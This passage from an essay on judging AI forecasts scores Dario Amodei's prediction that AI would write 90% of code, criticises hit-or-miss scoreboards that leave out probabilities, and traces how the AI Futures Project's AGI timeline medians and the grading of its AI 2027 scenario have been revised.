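| Everything programmers write anywhere | Missed, almost certainly | AI's share was well short of 90% even at Anthropic |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | Missed | About 50% in October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Possibly met | Probably closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 |
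| Merged code on particular Anthropic teams | Met by a minority of teams | About 90% on those teams in October 2025 |

The second row is the fairest reading of a claim about Anthropic, because people usually mean merged code when they discuss how much an engineer has written. Anthropic did reach 90% later. The Council on Foreign Relations put AI's share of the company's code at 80% around the middle of 2026. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to the company's share-sale filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That is 18 months after the forecast and a year after the latest deadline, at the limit of Todd's allowance.

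The critic's timing was also a little early. Redwood Research guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true in 9 to 15 months. That period ended in June 2026, when the share was apparently still about 80%. The sources may have counted code differently, so the comparison is rough.

Some individual engineers reached this point sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that AI was writing all of their code. Another possible reading of the claim counts only an individual engineer's code. It is the easiest to satisfy, since a company needs only one such engineer.

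Amodei gave no probability, so scoring his forecast requires guessing one. Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance within six months. With that figure, his Brier score is 0.42 under the reading in the second row and 0.12 under the reading in the third. The post's writer thinks their own forecast would have scored better than his, but they hadn't written down a full set of odds either.

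Even if the prediction had clearly come true, it would have meant less than it seemed to. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, so the post's guess is that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code.

### What a hit-or-miss scoreboard leaves out

The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades well-known AI predictions as hits or misses. It publishes its grading rules, links to dated evidence and keeps a history of each verdict, which is better than most journalism on the subject. As of 4 September 2026, it had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts and graded one of those five (20%) a hit. The misses included "AI writes 90% of code".

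The forecast was a miss on either of its two most natural readings. But the scorecard's label doesn't specify a codebase, and Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 gets the same verdict. The scorecard therefore doesn't distinguish a forecast that came true a year late at the forecaster's own company from one that was wrong by an unknown and possibly much larger margin.

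The ledger's only hit shows the problem with leaving out probabilities. The ledger credits the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's system did. The entry comes from a bet with another researcher, Paul Christiano, in which Yudkowsky put the chance at only "at least 16%" and Christiano put it at 8%. A 16% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.71, worse than the 0.42 for Amodei's "miss".

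Brier scores compare people fairly only when they have answered the same questions, so Yudkowsky's score doesn't make him the worse forecaster. The gold medal was much harder to predict, and on that question he beat Christiano, who scored 0.85.

A scoreboard can also judge a forecast by a different event from the one predicted. One scoreboard quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2016 that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training them. It judges this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and cites a 17.3% rise in their number. On that evidence Hinton's advice was poor, but his forecast was about skill, and the number of radiologists can grow even as AI becomes better than them at reading scans. Testing the forecast would require comparing AI's diagnoses with those of radiologists.

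The 20% is also easy to misuse as a measure of how often AI forecasters are right. The site logs "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than average. Forecasts with near dates are usually the first to fail, while an entry such as "human-level AI a decade out" stays pending for years.

### Eight years of one group's dates

The AI Futures Project has published a history of two of its forecasters' medians for AGI, with links to many of the original statements. April 2026's figures come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved both about a year and a half earlier:

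| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 was reconstructed later from the 30% chance he gave to 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus. Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made two of his changes, which is a good argument for recording the reason for a change on the day it is made.

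Where the reasons for a changed forecast are still available, most are specific enough to dispute. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating AI's progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU. In 2025 he moved it from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its model. Kokotajlo dropped his forecast of 2027 in February 2025, mainly because a colleague's argument convinced him.

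The group also grades its scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing how fast each measure moved with how fast the story had it moving. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Some of the results behind that figure were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
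| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the grader averages. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging every individual prediction gave 75%, or 84% using the median. AI's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace if the grader used a central run of the group's 2025 model, or 0.66 times if the grader used the curve the group had published, which contained an error. By August 2026, with more data, the group's range was 70% to 90%. The group conceded that the scenario's chapter on mid-2026 appeared to be wrong, since China had apparently not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project.

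The scenario has AI close to automating all coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 70% of the scenario's pace, this would take 30 months, until October 2027, and at 90% it would take 23 months, until March 2027. These dates assume that the pace stays constant and that benchmarks, revenue and valuations are some indication of how close AI is to automating coding. The authors also chose the measures and graded their own predictions, so an outside grader would be more convincing, though few forecasters have published this much that can be graded.

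The next revision was much larger. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings about Anthropic put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, which would mean a Brier score above 0.92. They published that figure, listed possible faults in their model and admitted that they had reached no strong conclusions about which of them had caused the error.

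Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they moved too far. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but then grew less comfortable with that position. His main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation could come soon. They expect the delay afterwards, when AI has to learn fields where data is slow to collect, and METR's evidence doesn't cover that step. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up.

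The first objection is strong against the group's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. It is much weaker against their forecast for AI research itself. A reader who logs the two forecasts separately will be able to see by the end of 2027 which one should have been revised.

### Is a moving date crying wolf?

Critics of short timelines say that forecasters always put AGI a few years away and pick a new year whenever the old one gets close. Kokotajlo's history gives them some support. From the end of 2022 until April 2026, his median forecast was always between about two and about five years away.

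Some of that movement is arithmetic. The invented forecaster from earlier gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and had a median in early 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI and nothing else changes the forecaster's mind, those 15 points drop out and the median moves to the middle of 2032, about 17 months later. It would be a mistake for the forecaster not to move it.

Forecasters should therefore revise their dates as the evidence changes, but the reply can excuse too much, because someone who never commits to odds can also call every retreat an update. The direction of the revisions helps distinguish updates from retreats. A forecaster who has used the available evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move their forecast. If the dates slip every year by more than the arithmetic allows, the forecaster has been ignoring something. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's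 medians have moved both ways, and Lifland's moved decades earlier between 2021 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the charge, though it doesn't show that their current dates are right.

The boy who cried wolf also never gave a probability. If he had said "one in five" each time, he would have been perfectly calibrated with four false alarms for every wolf, and the villagers could have decided whether a one-in-five chance justified coming. People who hear only "wolf" will reasonably stop listening after the third or fourth false alarm. So the charge of crying wolf is fairer against forecasters and headline writers who leave out the odds than against those who revise them.

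Keeping score is fairest against people who won't concede a miss. Redwood Research was less troubled by the optimism of Amodei's forecast about code than by his calling it "absolutely true" afterwards. In the same post, Redwood worries that Anthropic will do the same with its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, now weeks away, or will admit the error late.

### Updates and corrections

A reporter who returns to an old forecast should say whether the forecaster changed their mind, the date arrived, or the original story was wrong. If the forecaster changed their mind, the reporter should give the old and new numbers, the date of each, and the forecaster's reason. If the date arrived, the reporter should score the forecast or explain why nobody can. Only an error in the original story calls for a correction, which should repeat the faulty wording, as the Forecasting Research Institute's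 critics did when they pointed out that it had presented expected votes as a probability. Otherwise, readers who remember the old version won't know it was wrong.

For Amodei's forecast, a fair entry would be:

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. He didn't say whose code or give odds. An outside estimate found that AI wrote about half of the merged code at his company, Anthropic, in October 2025. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September 2026. The forecast came true at Anthropic about a year late, and there is no good evidence that it has come true for programmers in general.
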